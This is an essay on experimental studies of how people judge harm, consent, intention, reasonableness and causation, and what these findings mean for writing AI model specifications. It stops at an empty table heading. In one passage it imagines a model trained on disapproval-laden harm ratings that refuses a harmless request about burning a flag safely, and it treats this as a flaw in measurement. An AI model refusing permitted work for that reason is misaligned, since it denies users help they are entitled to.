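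People distinguish harm from wrongdoing most clearly when an act hurts someone but nobody objects to it. Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow collected such cases in 2022 and called them wrongless harms. In one, a boxer hits an opponent to win a match. In another, a student breaks up with her boyfriend to have more time for her career, knowing that he will be depressed. Participants agreed that both characters put their own interests first, but didn't think they had done anything morally wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that no single template explains when people think a harmful act is wrong.

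Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, replied that Royzman and Borislow had not asked whether the acts were unjust. Kürthy and Sousa wrote a fair and an unfair version of four of the stories, and 888 Americans each read one version of one story. In one story, Mark runs a start-up and decides not to renew the contracts of Georgie and Pitt, knowing that the news will distress them. In the fair version, they are the least experienced employees and Mark needs the savings to make a profit. In the unfair version, they have worked exceptionally hard, and the company is already very successful and will gain only a little.

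In all four stories, participants were more likely to say that the character had acted wrongly after reading the unfair version. The association between version and judgment ranged from 0.29 in Mark's story to 0.84 in a story about a boxer who throws an illegal punch, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A computer assigned the versions at random, so the changes to the stories must have caused the difference. But Kürthy and Sousa acknowledge that "morally wrong" may mean something like "unjustly harmful" in English, in which case the experiment would be better evidence of what the phrase means than of how people think about morality.

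Royzman and Borislow (2023) answered that people sometimes see injustice in an act without thinking it wrong. Kürthy and Sousa's first experiment contains some apparent examples. In one story, a character saves their own life and someone else dies as a result, and 12% of participants chose "unjust" but not "morally wrong". Kürthy and Sousa suggest that these participants thought the death was unjust but did not blame the character.

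Both sides in this debate are trying to explain the word "wrong". Kürthy and Sousa asked whether Mark could foresee his employees' distress, but not whether he harmed them. Adding that question to their stories could test how people use the word "harm". If more people said that Mark harmed Georgie and Pitt in the unfair version, even though the two lost the same jobs, people would seem to use "harm" to express disapproval as well as to describe damage. The researcher would have to state how upset Georgie and Pitt were and how long they took to find new work, because readers may otherwise assume that people who had worked harder suffered more.

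### If "harm" partly reports disapproval

If people do use "harm" partly to express disapproval, an instruction to weigh harms, such as the one in Anthropic's constitution, becomes partly circular. Suppose a user asks how to burn a flag safely in an empty back yard. Someone who finds flag burning offensive may call the request harmful without being able to name anyone who would be worse off. A model that learns from such ratings would refuse because people disapprove, although its developer meant it to refuse only when someone might get hurt.

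Conversely, if people don't call acceptable acts harmful, a model may learn to overlook the damage those acts do. Mark may be entitled to let two employees go, but an assistant that helps him write to them should still notice that the letter will upset them.

Researchers can reduce both problems by asking participants first who would be worse off and in what way, and then whether the act would be wrong. Specification writers can similarly use "injury", "distress" or "loss of money" instead of "harm" wherever an instruction is about effects. Anthropic's list of kinds of harm is partly specific in this way, but it ends with "or other", so a reader could still count an act as harmful because they disapprove of it.

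This problem seems to affect ratings of consent less, since ratings of wrongness did not significantly predict them when Sommers compared deception with blackmail. No comparable result exists for "harm", so a developer has less reason to trust ratings of harm than ratings of consent.

### How harmful is a request to an AI?

AI developers nevertheless rely on such ratings to train and test the filters that determine which requests a model should refuse. Most datasets label each request as harmful or harmless. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a graded scale and focused on requests that people disagree about.

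The study began with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. For each one, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 11 prompts on the same topic, from level 0.0 (completely benign) to level 1.0 (unmistakably harmful), 62,612 in total. Its instructions included an example about persuasive writing. At level 0.0, the user wants help with a fair review of a laptop. At level 0.5, the user wants to promote a product and play down its drawbacks, and at level 1.0, the user wants five fake one-star reviews of a café down the street.

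Other models then labelled each prompt with the values at stake and the harmful actions and effects it might involve. Li and colleagues then chose 150 prompts on varied topics using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a selection and keeps the better versions. They set it to favour borderline cases, with a target of 64% of the prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2% from the two extremes.

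Li and colleagues recruited 108 people in the United States and excluded eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. Participants used their own values to rate everything in between.

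Ratings generally rose with the level that DeepSeek-V3 had assigned (a rank correlation of 0.59). Participants also rated a few clear cases from other datasets, giving the harmful ones an average of 92 and the harmless ones 7. They disagreed most about prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.8. One divisive prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Participants couldn't tell from the prompt whether it came from a student writing an essay or from someone in danger.

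The content of a prompt explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those that involved psychological or social harm received lower ones. Participants' personal traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion were not significant predictors by themselves.

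McGrath and Haslam found the opposite for liberals, who applied harm-related concepts more broadly in their samples. The two surveys are hard to compare directly because judging whether a prank is bullying differs from judging whether an AI should answer a question about guns. Liberals may be more likely to see prejudice in Dolly's gesture but less worried about giving people information. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot assume that people who apply harm-related concepts broadly in one survey will see more harm in another.

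Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict each person's ratings. They gave the models information from 100 of the prompts and asked them to predict the ratings for the other 50. The table shows the average error on the 100-point scale for random guesses and for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Information given to the model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 39 |
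| The prompt to be rated | 26 |
| The group's average ratings of 100 other prompts | 25 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 other prompts | 20 |

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 when given a person's own ratings. Newer models may do better than either, but an average rating will remain a poor guide to any one person's opinion if people really disagree. Part of the gain from personal ratings may also come from a model learning how someone uses the scale, which it can do from 100 of their ratings, rather than what they consider harmful. One person may give a 60 to a request that worries them slightly, while another gives a 30 for the same degree of worry. Researchers could separate scale use from views about harm by testing whether a model predicts how each person ranks the prompts.

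GPT-4.1 summarized in writing what each person valued, based on some of their ratings. It predicted the person's other ratings less accurately from this summary than from the ratings it had summarized. A specification is also a written summary of what people value, so it may lose information in the same way.

### Two cafés again

The harm levels in PluriHarms mix danger with disapproval. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 that it could raise a prompt's level by making the harmful use more specific, hinting at something forbidden, or making the request seem morally wrong to more people. The correlation between these levels and human ratings therefore can't show whether participants were responding to danger or to disapproval.

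The requested fake reviews, for example, would take customers from a café, as would the earlier advertisement for a rival, but almost everyone would disapprove of the reviews and hardly anyone of the advertisement. A researcher could tell participants that each would cost the café the same amount of money and ask how harmful each request is. If the ratings still differed widely, participants might be reporting disapproval, but they might also be thinking of the people the reviews deceive, or comparing the café's losses with what it could expect from fair competition. The researcher would therefore need to ask specifically about harm to the café.

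Ratings in other datasets also depend on whose harm the rater has in mind. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people about 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Participants rated how harmful they found each item and how harmful other people would find it. On average, they gave lower ratings when they answered for themselves. The differences between groups were modest, and smaller when people answered for others. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55 when they answered for themselves and 0.52 when they answered for others. The probabilities that a Black participant's rating was higher than a white participant's were 0.57 and 0.53. If a questionnaire asks only "Is this harmful?", each person has to decide whether to answer for themselves or for others.

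The same participants wrote 5,372 comments on their ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that poor image quality, distortions and mismatches between the prompt and the picture influenced judgments of safety. Some of the ratings therefore measured how well the AI had drawn the picture, which is another threat to validity.

Overall agreement among the participants was low, at 0.24 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Rastogi and colleagues had chosen images on which trained safety raters disagreed, and Li and colleagues had favoured borderline prompts, so neither dataset can be used to estimate how often people disagree about the requests an assistant normally receives.

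People agree more often at the extremes. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared annotators' labels for 225 prompts that at least two people had rated. In 24% of the pairs of labels, both people chose "completely harmful", and in another 16% both chose "completely safe". To learn how often people disagree over the word "harm" in practice, a developer would need a random sample of real requests and separate questions about who would be worse off and whether helping would be wrong.

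## Whether the answers are stable and match real conduct

Asking about loss and wrongness separately helps only if people would give much the same answers when asked again. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration estimated that only 33% to 50% of the studies in leading psychology journals in 2008 would give the same result if repeated. Experimental philosophy has done better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 of its studies from 2003 to 2015, and about 70% gave the same result.

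Nobody has produced such an estimate for experimental jurisprudence. There is some reason for optimism, since its methods resemble those of experimental philosophy, and many of its researchers now publish their data and preregister their studies, committing to a sample size and an analysis before seeing any results. But the 70% figure is rough. If the 40 studies were a random sample of the field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 84%. Even at the upper end of that range, a specification writer who relies on a single unrepeated experiment is taking a risk. Replications also use new participants, so they can't show whether the same person would give the same answer a month later.

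Some findings are more stable than average. In three of Sommers's studies, participants rated a woman's consent after a man lied to her about being married, and the mean ratings were within three points of each other even though the characters and details varied. Sommers ran all three studies, so an independent replication would still be useful.

### Who is answering

Many researchers recruit participants through websites that pay people to do small tasks. The quality of data from the best known of these, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, has fallen sharply. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, date the decline to the summer of 2018 and give two possible causes: automated accounts and less sincere answers. They ran their own experiments on the site in the autumn of 2017, before the decline.

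Careless answers are a bigger problem for measuring whether people agree than for comparing two versions of a vignette. Suppose that true ratings of the fasting man's consent average 80 when the seller is honest and 60 when he lies, but 30% of participants move the slider at random, so that their ratings average 50. The two means become 71 and 57. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14 but keeps its direction, so random answers are more likely to hide an effect than to invent one. In a study of agreement, however, they can make a near-consensus look like substantial disagreement. If only 10% of attentive participants would say yes to a question, and 30% of the sample answers by tossing a coin, 22% of the sample will say yes.

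A participant can now also paste the vignette into a chatbot and submit its answer. Unlike random answers, these would probably resemble one another, so the public would seem more united than it is. Comprehension questions wouldn't catch them, since a chatbot can answer those too. A developer who surveys the public to find out whether a model understands "consent" as people do may end up partly comparing one model with another. Sommers's experiments on deception, and those with Demaree-Cotton on capacity, came out before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Anyone who repeats them now will need a way to confirm that people wrote the answers, such as running part of the study in person.

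### The words beside a word

Attentive people can also answer differently because the questionnaire mentions different words. Mott and Solomon tested this with "knowingly" and "recklessly", two terms from American criminal law that can determine whether a killing is murder or manslaughter.

Participants imagined that they were jurors in the trial of Joseph, who stole a car and fled from the police at about ninety miles an hour. He crossed to the wrong side of a highway and, coming round a curve, hit another car and killed its driver. The judge explained that Joseph was guilty of second-degree murder only if he caused the death knowingly, meaning that he was aware it was practically certain. All participants read the same facts, but some read only about "knowingly", while others also read about "recklessly", which the judge defined as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable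 risk.

| Judgment | Participants | Yes, when the word appeared alone | Yes, when the second word also appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowingly", choosing a single label | 202 | 73% | 17% |
| "Knowingly", with a separate question about "recklessly" | 198 | 58% | 34% |
| The same, but half the participants saw no legal definitions | 317 | 54% | 34% |
| "Knowingly", with "recklessly" mentioned but not asked about | 243 | 57% | 44% |
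| "Recklessly", with "negligently" mentioned but not asked about | 243 | 66% | 48% |

The first row is the least surprising, because someone who thinks both labels fit has to pick the better one. In the second row, nobody had to choose. Of the 35 people who saw both questions and said Joseph acted knowingly, 30 also said he acted recklessly. They clearly didn't treat the words as exclusive, but agreement with "knowingly" still fell by 24 points.

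Participants might have called Joseph's act "knowing" only because they wanted to condemn him and had no other word for it. The fourth experiment tested this. Some participants read about recklessness but could not say that Joseph was reckless, so "knowingly" was still the only way to condemn him. Fewer of them used it than participants who had not read about recklessness, though the difference was only just significant. When Mott and Solomon combined this experiment with a nearly identical study, for 536 people in total, the figures were 46% for those who had read about recklessness and 59% for those who had not, and the evidence was much stronger. The last experiment used a different story, about a racing driver who tries to overtake where there isn't enough room, and found a similar drop for "recklessly".

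Mott and Solomon conclude that the words are contrast sensitive, so their meaning shifts with the alternatives a reader has in mind. They concede that this may happen because people interpret words in context, not because the words have several stored meanings. The instructions may have encouraged the shift, since the judge in the longer version also says that Joseph isn't guilty of murder "even if" he caused the death recklessly, which a reader could take as a hint that he was reckless. The effect matters more than the explanation to someone drafting a specification, because specifications also contain hints of this kind.

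The legal definitions, by contrast, made almost no difference. Averaged over the versions with and without "recklessly", about 43% of participants said "knowingly" whether or not they had read the definitions. A writer who wants human readers to interpret a term narrowly may therefore achieve more by mentioning a neighbouring term alongside it than by defining it.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on "consent" or "harm", and concepts may not all behave the same way. Mott and Solomon describe earlier research on a related effect, in which people are less likely to put something in one category if it resembles members of a rival category. The effect appeared for diseases and virtues but not for the other five abstract categories tested, which included crimes, emotions and art forms.

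If "consent" is contrast sensitive, a survey that asks only whether the fasting man consented will overstate how many people would say so in other settings. Some may say yes because the only alternative is to deny that he agreed to anything. Fewer may say he consented if they can also choose "he went along with it". Sommers's participants rated Ann's "permission" well above her "consent" when Kevin threatened her, and part of that gap may come from seeing both words on one questionnaire. The experiment on the tenant's silent assistant has the same problem because offering "failed to help" as an answer may narrow what participants mean by "harmed". A researcher could separate the effect of seeing a second phrase from the effect of being able to choose it, as Mott and Solomon did, by mentioning the phrase to some participants without offering it as an answer.

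Researchers should test a word alongside the terms that will appear with it in the specification. Anthropic's constitution lists consent with seven other factors, including the vulnerability of the people involved, so participants should see the whole list before they judge the case. An editor who later adds a factor should expect readers to interpret the existing ones differently. Suppose a new edition listed "whether the person understood the risk" as a separate item. Readers might then take "consent" to mean only saying yes, and the unedited word would cover more cases than before.

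### What else changed in Knobe's story

A result can be highly repeatable and still be hard to interpret. Researchers have repeatedly reproduced Knobe's finding from the chairman story that people call a bad side effect intentional far more often than a good one. The two versions of the story differ in another word besides "harm" and "help", and the conversation takes a different course in each, though summaries of the experiment usually say that only those two words change.

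In both versions, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one, the vice-president adds, "but it will also harm the environment", and in the other, "and it will also help the environment". The chairman gives nearly the same reply to both, that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. After "but", he is overruling an objection, whereas after "and", he is explaining that what sounds like a second reason for the programme isn't his reason.

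The question may therefore mean different things after the two stories. After the story about harm, "Did he do it intentionally?" sounds like a question about responsibility, about whether he chose this knowing what would happen. In the story about help, the characters have just discussed what the programme is for, so the same question sounds like one about his aim, which he has just said was not to help. Knobe's later figures fit this reading. When he asked whether it was the chairman's "intention" to harm the environment, only 29% said yes, compared with 87% who said that he harmed it "intentionally".

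Other stories suggest that the badness of the side effect isn't all that matters. In one by Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman, Ann fills in a pond on her land because of the mosquitoes, knowing and regretting that this will make some children sad. Most participants said that she didn't make them sad intentionally, even though the effect is bad. Ann treats the children's sadness as an objection and justifies going ahead, whereas the chairman brushes the objection aside. In a story by Thomas Nadelhoffer, a sniper realises that firing will heat the barrel of his gun, but doesn't care because he won't have to touch it. A hot barrel is morally neutral, yet 68% said that he heated it intentionally. The story introduces the heat with "however", as something that might have counted against firing.

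This is a reading of the texts, not an experiment, so it shows that Knobe's comparison changes several things at once but not which of them affects the answers. The word "but" alone may contribute very little. The features may also be impossible to separate completely, since people naturally mention a bad side effect as an objection and a good one as a recommendation. A researcher could still combine them differently, for example by having a vice-president who hates environmentalists present the harm as an advantage.

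The invented pair of stories about the fast has a similar flaw. In the truthful version, the man overrules an objection from the seller, as the chairman did, and this may make his choice look more deliberate. In the other version, nobody objects. Higher ratings for the truthful version could reflect the warning he dismissed as well as the absence of a lie. A better pair would have the seller promise both times that the fast cures an invented illness, and would change only whether the promise is true.

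### Handing over the phone

Even a perfectly matched pair of stories asks people to imagine a situation they aren't in. Sommers and Bohns measured how much this matters for consent in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), with police searches in mind. American police can search someone without a warrant if the person agrees voluntarily, and courts often decide whether consent was voluntary by asking whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse.

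In the first experiment, 203 students at an American university came to a laboratory one at a time. For about half of them, an experimenter asked the student to unlock their phone and hand it over, saying only that the experimenter needed to take it out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes, and they dropped the request if a student declined. The other students sat in the same laboratory, read the same request on paper, and said whether a reasonable person would hand over the phone and whether they would do so themselves. The second experiment used the same design, but half of the students were told that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their participation or payment.

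| Version | Handed over the phone | Predicted that they would | Predicted that a reasonable person would |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 97% | 28% | 14% |
| Second experiment, no notice | 90% | 12% | 27% |
| Second experiment, right to refuse explained | 83% | 30% | 39% |

In the first experiment, 100 of the 103 students who received the request complied, 56 of them without hesitating. Among those who only imagined the request, the share who predicted they would comply was about 70 percentage points lower.

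The last two columns also show a result that reversed between experiments. In the first, students thought they were *more* likely to comply than a reasonable person, a highly significant difference that Sommers and Bohns hadn't expected. In the second, students who imagined the request thought they were significantly *less* likely to comply than a reasonable person. If the research had stopped after one study, someone might have built a theory on the first result.

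The main finding has held up much better. A follow-up, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), found that 27% of people predicted that they would permit such a search and 92% did. The gap also appeared for searches of bags, in a more representative sample, and when accurate predictions earned money. It also appears with police requests. In Los Angeles police data for six months of 2006, officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. In the 2019 article, 99 people recruited online guessed how many had agreed, with a dollar for anyone who came within three of the right number. Their average guess was 65%.

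Some students may have complied because they trusted the experimenter or had nothing on their phones that they minded anyone seeing, rather than because they felt forced. So Sommers and Bohns also asked how easy, comfortable, awkward, free and pressured it felt, or would feel, to refuse. They combined the answers into one scale from 1 to 7, on which higher numbers mean more freedom. Students who had faced the request averaged 3.3, and those who imagined a reasonable person facing it averaged 4.1. The second group therefore overestimated how free people would feel. The difference is large (a *d* of 0.8), but much smaller than the gap between predicted and actual behaviour.

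### What a written case leaves out

These experiments give reason to doubt that people can judge from a description whether a particular agreement was voluntary. The pressure in the laboratory came from a polite request made in person, and most of it was lost when the request appeared on paper. Vignettes about consent may lose it too. When Sommers's participants gave a high consent rating to the man who agreed to a police search, they may have pictured someone who could easily have said no.

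Comparisons between stories are more reliable than the ratings themselves, because a social pressure that readers overlook in both versions largely cancels out. It won't cancel out when the versions contain different kinds of pressure. Readers can see that blackmail is coercive, but they may miss the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face, so the gap between ratings of Ann's consent after a lie and after a threat could be somewhat too wide.

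None of this shows that people have the wrong concept of consent. The students answered questions about what someone would do and how free it would feel, not about whether handing over the phone was consent. Two people can agree that consent requires freedom to refuse and still disagree about a case because one of them has overestimated how free the person was, which is a mistake about the facts rather than the concept. A researcher could check by giving participants a vignette about the phone and telling half of them that nearly everyone complies and that many find it hard to refuse. If that half gave lower ratings of consent than the other half, the concept would seem sensitive to pressure that readers usually miss. If the ratings were the same, people might think that this sort of awkwardness doesn't count against consent at all.

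Critics of vignettes complain that hypothetical answers don't match conduct. Defenders reply that much of experimental jurisprudence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, aims to understand human judgment and doesn't try to predict behaviour. This reply is sound when we want to learn what people call consent, because we then need their judgments about cases, even if they would misjudge their own courage in a laboratory. Critics answer that vignettes are short, abstract and cut off from ordinary life, and that law is a social practice which researchers should also study through observation, interviews and experiments on behaviour. The two positions are compatible because they concern different things an author might want to know.

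A specification needs both kinds of knowledge. Vignettes can help establish that consent requires a certain freedom to refuse, but the model must then decide whether an actual user has that freedom, usually from text alone. A typed "yes" reveals little about whether a manager is standing behind the user, for example. The model's position is therefore closer to that of the students who read about the request than to that of the students who faced it.

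An AI system may put less pressure on people to agree than an experimenter does. Sommers and Bohns cite earlier studies in which people agreed less often to requests made by email or flyer than to requests made in person, and they planned to test whether a written form would make refusal easier. Refusing software doesn't risk offending a person, but whether its requests still create pressure needs testing, particularly if the software talks like a person.

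The phone experiments give only weak support for having the model remind users that they can decline. Of the students who received the notice, 81% were sure that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of the rest, but the notice didn't significantly change what they did or how free they felt. Compliance fell by 7 percentage points among the 105 students who faced the request, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 5, so the study was too small to show that the notice is useless. The wording of the reminder may also matter. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns later found that people feel freer when they have the actual words for saying no, so a permission box with a button marked "No, leave my files alone" might do more than a sentence about the user's rights.

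## Which kinds of concept resist the method

Some problems with vignettes come from the structure of the concept and would remain even if every participant answered carefully and gave the same answer a month later. An average rating is easy to interpret when everyone is making the same judgment, such as how tall someone is. But many words in law and ethics combine two judgments, for example about what people usually do and what they ought to do, and a single number can't show how much each contributed.

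### Reasonable amounts

Some amounts are defined by a standard, such as a "reasonable" period of notice. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether "reasonable" describes ordinary conduct or prescribes good conduct. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked some people to estimate the average amount of various things, others the ideal amount, and others the reasonable amount. The table gives some of the mean estimates, as reported in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025).

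| | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Unexpected costs on a $10,000 building project | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |

In each row the reasonable amount lies between the other two, and Tobia concludes that "reasonable" is a hybrid of the usual and the ideal. The survey recovers this relationship more reliably than any particular number. Tobia and colleagues put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. Italians thought it reasonable to hold 20 loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, while Americans thought 10 was reasonable. Both answers fell between the ideal and the average that each group gave, which were 12 and 30 for Italians and 6 and 12 for Americans.

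In every country except India, the median reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India, it did so for 30%, about what chance would produce. Counting ties as successes helps the theory; if they are not counted as successes, the share drops to 48.5% in Lithuania and zero in India but stays above half elsewhere.

Because each participant estimated only one kind of amount, the hybrid of usual and ideal may appear only in the group average. If half the participants think four hours of television is reasonable because it is usual, and half think two hours is reasonable because it is ideal, the mean is three hours even though nobody chose it. Asking the same people for the usual, ideal and reasonable amounts would show whether individuals combine the two standards.

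Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, did look at individuals, and tested a rival theory that is popular among economists of law. On this theory, someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it, and L the loss if the injury happens. Jaeger asked 99 people to act as jurors in four cases, each about a company that had skipped a precaution and injured someone. One company hadn't bought trucks with reinforced sides, though buying them would have saved society an expected $50,000. Participants read that either 10% or 90% of companies in its position would have bought the trucks, and that they cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra.

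Participants were more likely to find the company negligent when most others would have taken the precaution (77%) than when few would have (49%). Whether the precaution was worth its cost had no significant effect, even in a second experiment with a much larger difference in cost. Tobia and colleagues point out that the instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which favours common practice. They add that real jury instructions use similar language.

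The averages describe few individual jurors. Only 19 of the 99 followed common practice in all four cases. Five followed costs in all four, about as many as random verdicts would produce, and the other 75 did neither. When the company had followed common practice and the precaution wasn't worth its cost, 42% still found it negligent.

A specification that requires a model to take "reasonable" precautions may set a standard that falls whenever other AI systems take fewer precautions. An American court rejected a standard based only on custom in 1932 because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

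### Thick concepts

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling an interrogation cruel describes how the interrogators treated the suspect and condemns it. Thin concepts, such as "good", only evaluate. Philosophers also distinguish value-associated words such as "rainy", which usually but not necessarily suggest something unwelcome. A farmer in a drought may be delighted by a rainy day.

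Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, looked for evaluative uses of words in Reddit comments instead of running a survey. People tend to join adjectives of similar tone with "and", so the adjectives joined to a word are evidence of its tone. Baumgartner and Kneer trained a classifier on comments containing adjectives that researchers had already sorted into types, then applied it to new words. It classed 53% of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30% as value-associated and 17% as descriptive. Judges often use "ordinary" to explain "reasonable" to juries, but the classifier classed 84% of the uses of "ordinary" as descriptive.

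The classifier correctly labelled 91% of the comments in a test, but the test used the same adjectives as the training. Each adjective's score in a dictionary of word tone could also be worked out from the inputs, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise particular words. This might explain some odd results, such as "prudent" being classified as mostly descriptive.

Baumgartner and Kneer think their findings favour a prescriptive account of "reasonable" over Tobia's hybrid account. Their conclusion assumes that a hybrid word would be value-associated, and they leave it to defenders of the hybrid account to explain what they mean by "hybrid". If a hybrid word can be thick, both sets of findings could be right. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, still defends the hybrid account and describes ordinary reasonableness as an intermediate standard.

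Thick concepts such as cruelty are hard to survey because they both describe and evaluate, and people can disagree about either. Suppose participants rate how cruel it was to leave a dog outside overnight, and the mean is 50 out of 100. Some may think the dog hardly suffered, and others that it suffered but the owner had no choice. An author who wants a model to detect suffering needs to know which group is larger.

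### The puzzle about law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that every legal system must at least partly meet eight principles, one of which is that officials enforce the law as announced. In 2020, Raff Donelson and Ivar Hannikainen tested whether other people agree. They asked some participants whether the law as enforced in an imaginary society "could not differ much" from the law as announced, and others whether it "does not differ much". More people agreed with the first statement than with the second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

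This is strange, because anyone who thinks that enforcement couldn't differ from the announced law should also think that it doesn't. If, say, 70% of one group accepted the "could not" statement and 50% of the other accepted the "does not" statement, then at least 20% of people would contradict themselves if the same people judged both statements at those rates. The pattern also appeared among participants who said they had understood "could not" as a claim about what is possible, so misreading it as "should not" is probably not the whole explanation. Himma argues that if our concepts are coherent, it is hard to see what such results could tell us about them.

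If "law" were a thick concept, something would have to be enacted by a legislature and respect Fuller's principles to be a law, and the answers would be contradictory. Donelson later suggested that it is a dual character concept, with a descriptive criterion and a normative one, each defining its own sense of the word. The standard example is "scientist". Someone who runs experiments and publishes papers but cares nothing for the truth is a scientist in one sense, though many people would say they are not truly a scientist. Similarly, a legislature can enact something that is a law in the descriptive sense but violates the principles that a true law must respect.

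Brian Flanagan and Hannikainen found more direct evidence in 2022, when they asked about unjust statutes. Their participants' most common view was that such a statute is a law in one sense but not truly a law. A yes-or-no question would have forced these people to choose, and a sliding scale might have placed them near the middle, along with anyone who was simply unsure.

Sceptics reply that "law" simply has two separate meanings, much as "bank" can mean a riverside or a business. Others think philosophers can explain these answers without inventing a new type of concept. Unlike the two meanings of "bank", the two criteria for a scientist are connected, since running experiments is normally a way of seeking the truth. But the experiment on unjust statutes can't settle whether "law" is ambiguous, because people could give the same answer if it had two ordinary meanings.

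Someone writing a specification can often avoid the dispute over whether a word such as "law" is ambiguous or dual in character. Suppose a model must not help anyone break the law, and a user asks how to get round a statute that bars a minority from public libraries. On either view, the author should state whether the instruction covers every enacted statute.

### Causes and broken rules

Norms can also affect a judgment that seems purely factual. If John drives carelessly into Paul's fence, his carelessness caused the damage, but the damage also wouldn't have happened if a dealer hadn't sold John the car. This is why courts look for a proximate cause. Legal formalists think judges who apply the term are describing the world, while legal realists think they are deciding who ought to be held responsible.

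Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro argued in 2021 that ordinary causal judgments depend on norms. People tend to single out an abnormal event as the cause, meaning one that is unusual or breaks a rule. In a 1992 experiment, Mark Alicke described a speeding driver who had an accident that something else, such as an oil spill, also helped cause. Participants thought the driver played a greater causal role when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present.

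In *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, Güver and Kneer (2023) give an example, based on a Swiss case, in which a cat jumps onto a footpath, Lauren steps aside to avoid it, and Mark skates into her. The cat seems to be the cause of the collision. But if a rule forbids skating on the path, Mark seems to have contributed more, even though everyone moves as before.

Knobe and Shapiro claim that this way of selecting causes predicts many well-known American decisions. Anthony Sebok objects that another legal rule, the risk rule, explains recent cases better. Under the risk rule, careless people are liable only for the kind of harm that made their conduct careless. In a textbook example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. Giving a child a loaded gun is abnormal, and it led to the injury. But handing over the gun was careless because the child might have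 fired it, and a broken toe isn't that kind of harm, so the man isn't liable. Sebok concludes that ordinary causal judgments are of limited use in explaining the law.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tobia replies that Sebok makes an empirical assumption that the risk rule departs from ordinary judgments. But people might also deny that the man caused the broken toe, and researchers could ask them.

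Survey answers about what caused an outcome still have to be interpreted. Güver and Kneer describe several explanations of why breaking a rule raises causal ratings. A broken rule may make people imagine what would have happened if the person had obeyed it. "Caused" may be ambiguous between producing an outcome and being accountable for it. Blame may bias a purely descriptive judgment, or the ordinary concept of causing something may be close to that of being responsible for it. A high causal rating for someone who broke a rule is consistent with all of these explanations.

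Anthropic's constitution lists proximate cause and responsibility as separate factors. If a model has learned to use "cause" as these participants do, it may count the same broken rule under both.

### Contested and technical words

People may also disagree about a word because they have different values. American law professors, for example, disagree about what justifies punishment. In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 65% accepted the aim of keeping offenders from committing more crimes, and 40% accepted retribution. An average rating of how "just" a punishment is would combine these different views into one number.

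In an experiment published in 2000, John Darley, Kevin Carlsmith and Paul Robinson separated two aims of punishment, giving offenders what they deserve and preventing further crimes. Participants chose punishments for ten crimes that varied in seriousness and in how likely the offender was to reoffend. Their choices mainly followed seriousness. The researchers then asked them to choose again with each aim in mind. Participants chose much the same punishments as before when they tried to give offenders what they deserved, but gave more weight to the chance of reoffending when they tried to prevent further crimes. A survey like this can show what each aim implies and which one people apply by default, but not which one a specification should adopt.

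Technical words are risky to survey because participants may answer even if they have no settled way of using them. In 2011, Francis Shen and colleagues asked Americans to classify offenders' states of mind using the categories of a model criminal code. Participants recognised purposeful and blameless acts but had difficulty with the categories in between. Later studies found that people still confused knowledge with recklessness after training with a clearer version of the code.

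Experts may not use a term consistently either. Lewis describes a review by Scott Kim and colleagues of 131 English court cases about whether someone had the mental capacity to make a decision. To have capacity under the law, a person must be able to "understand" the relevant information and to "use or weigh" it. Judges and expert witnesses interpreted "understand" in eight ways, seven of which overlapped with their interpretations of "use or weigh".

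The table suggests questions that would reveal more than a single rating.

| Type of concept | Example | What an averaged rating hides | What question would work better |
|---|---|---|---|
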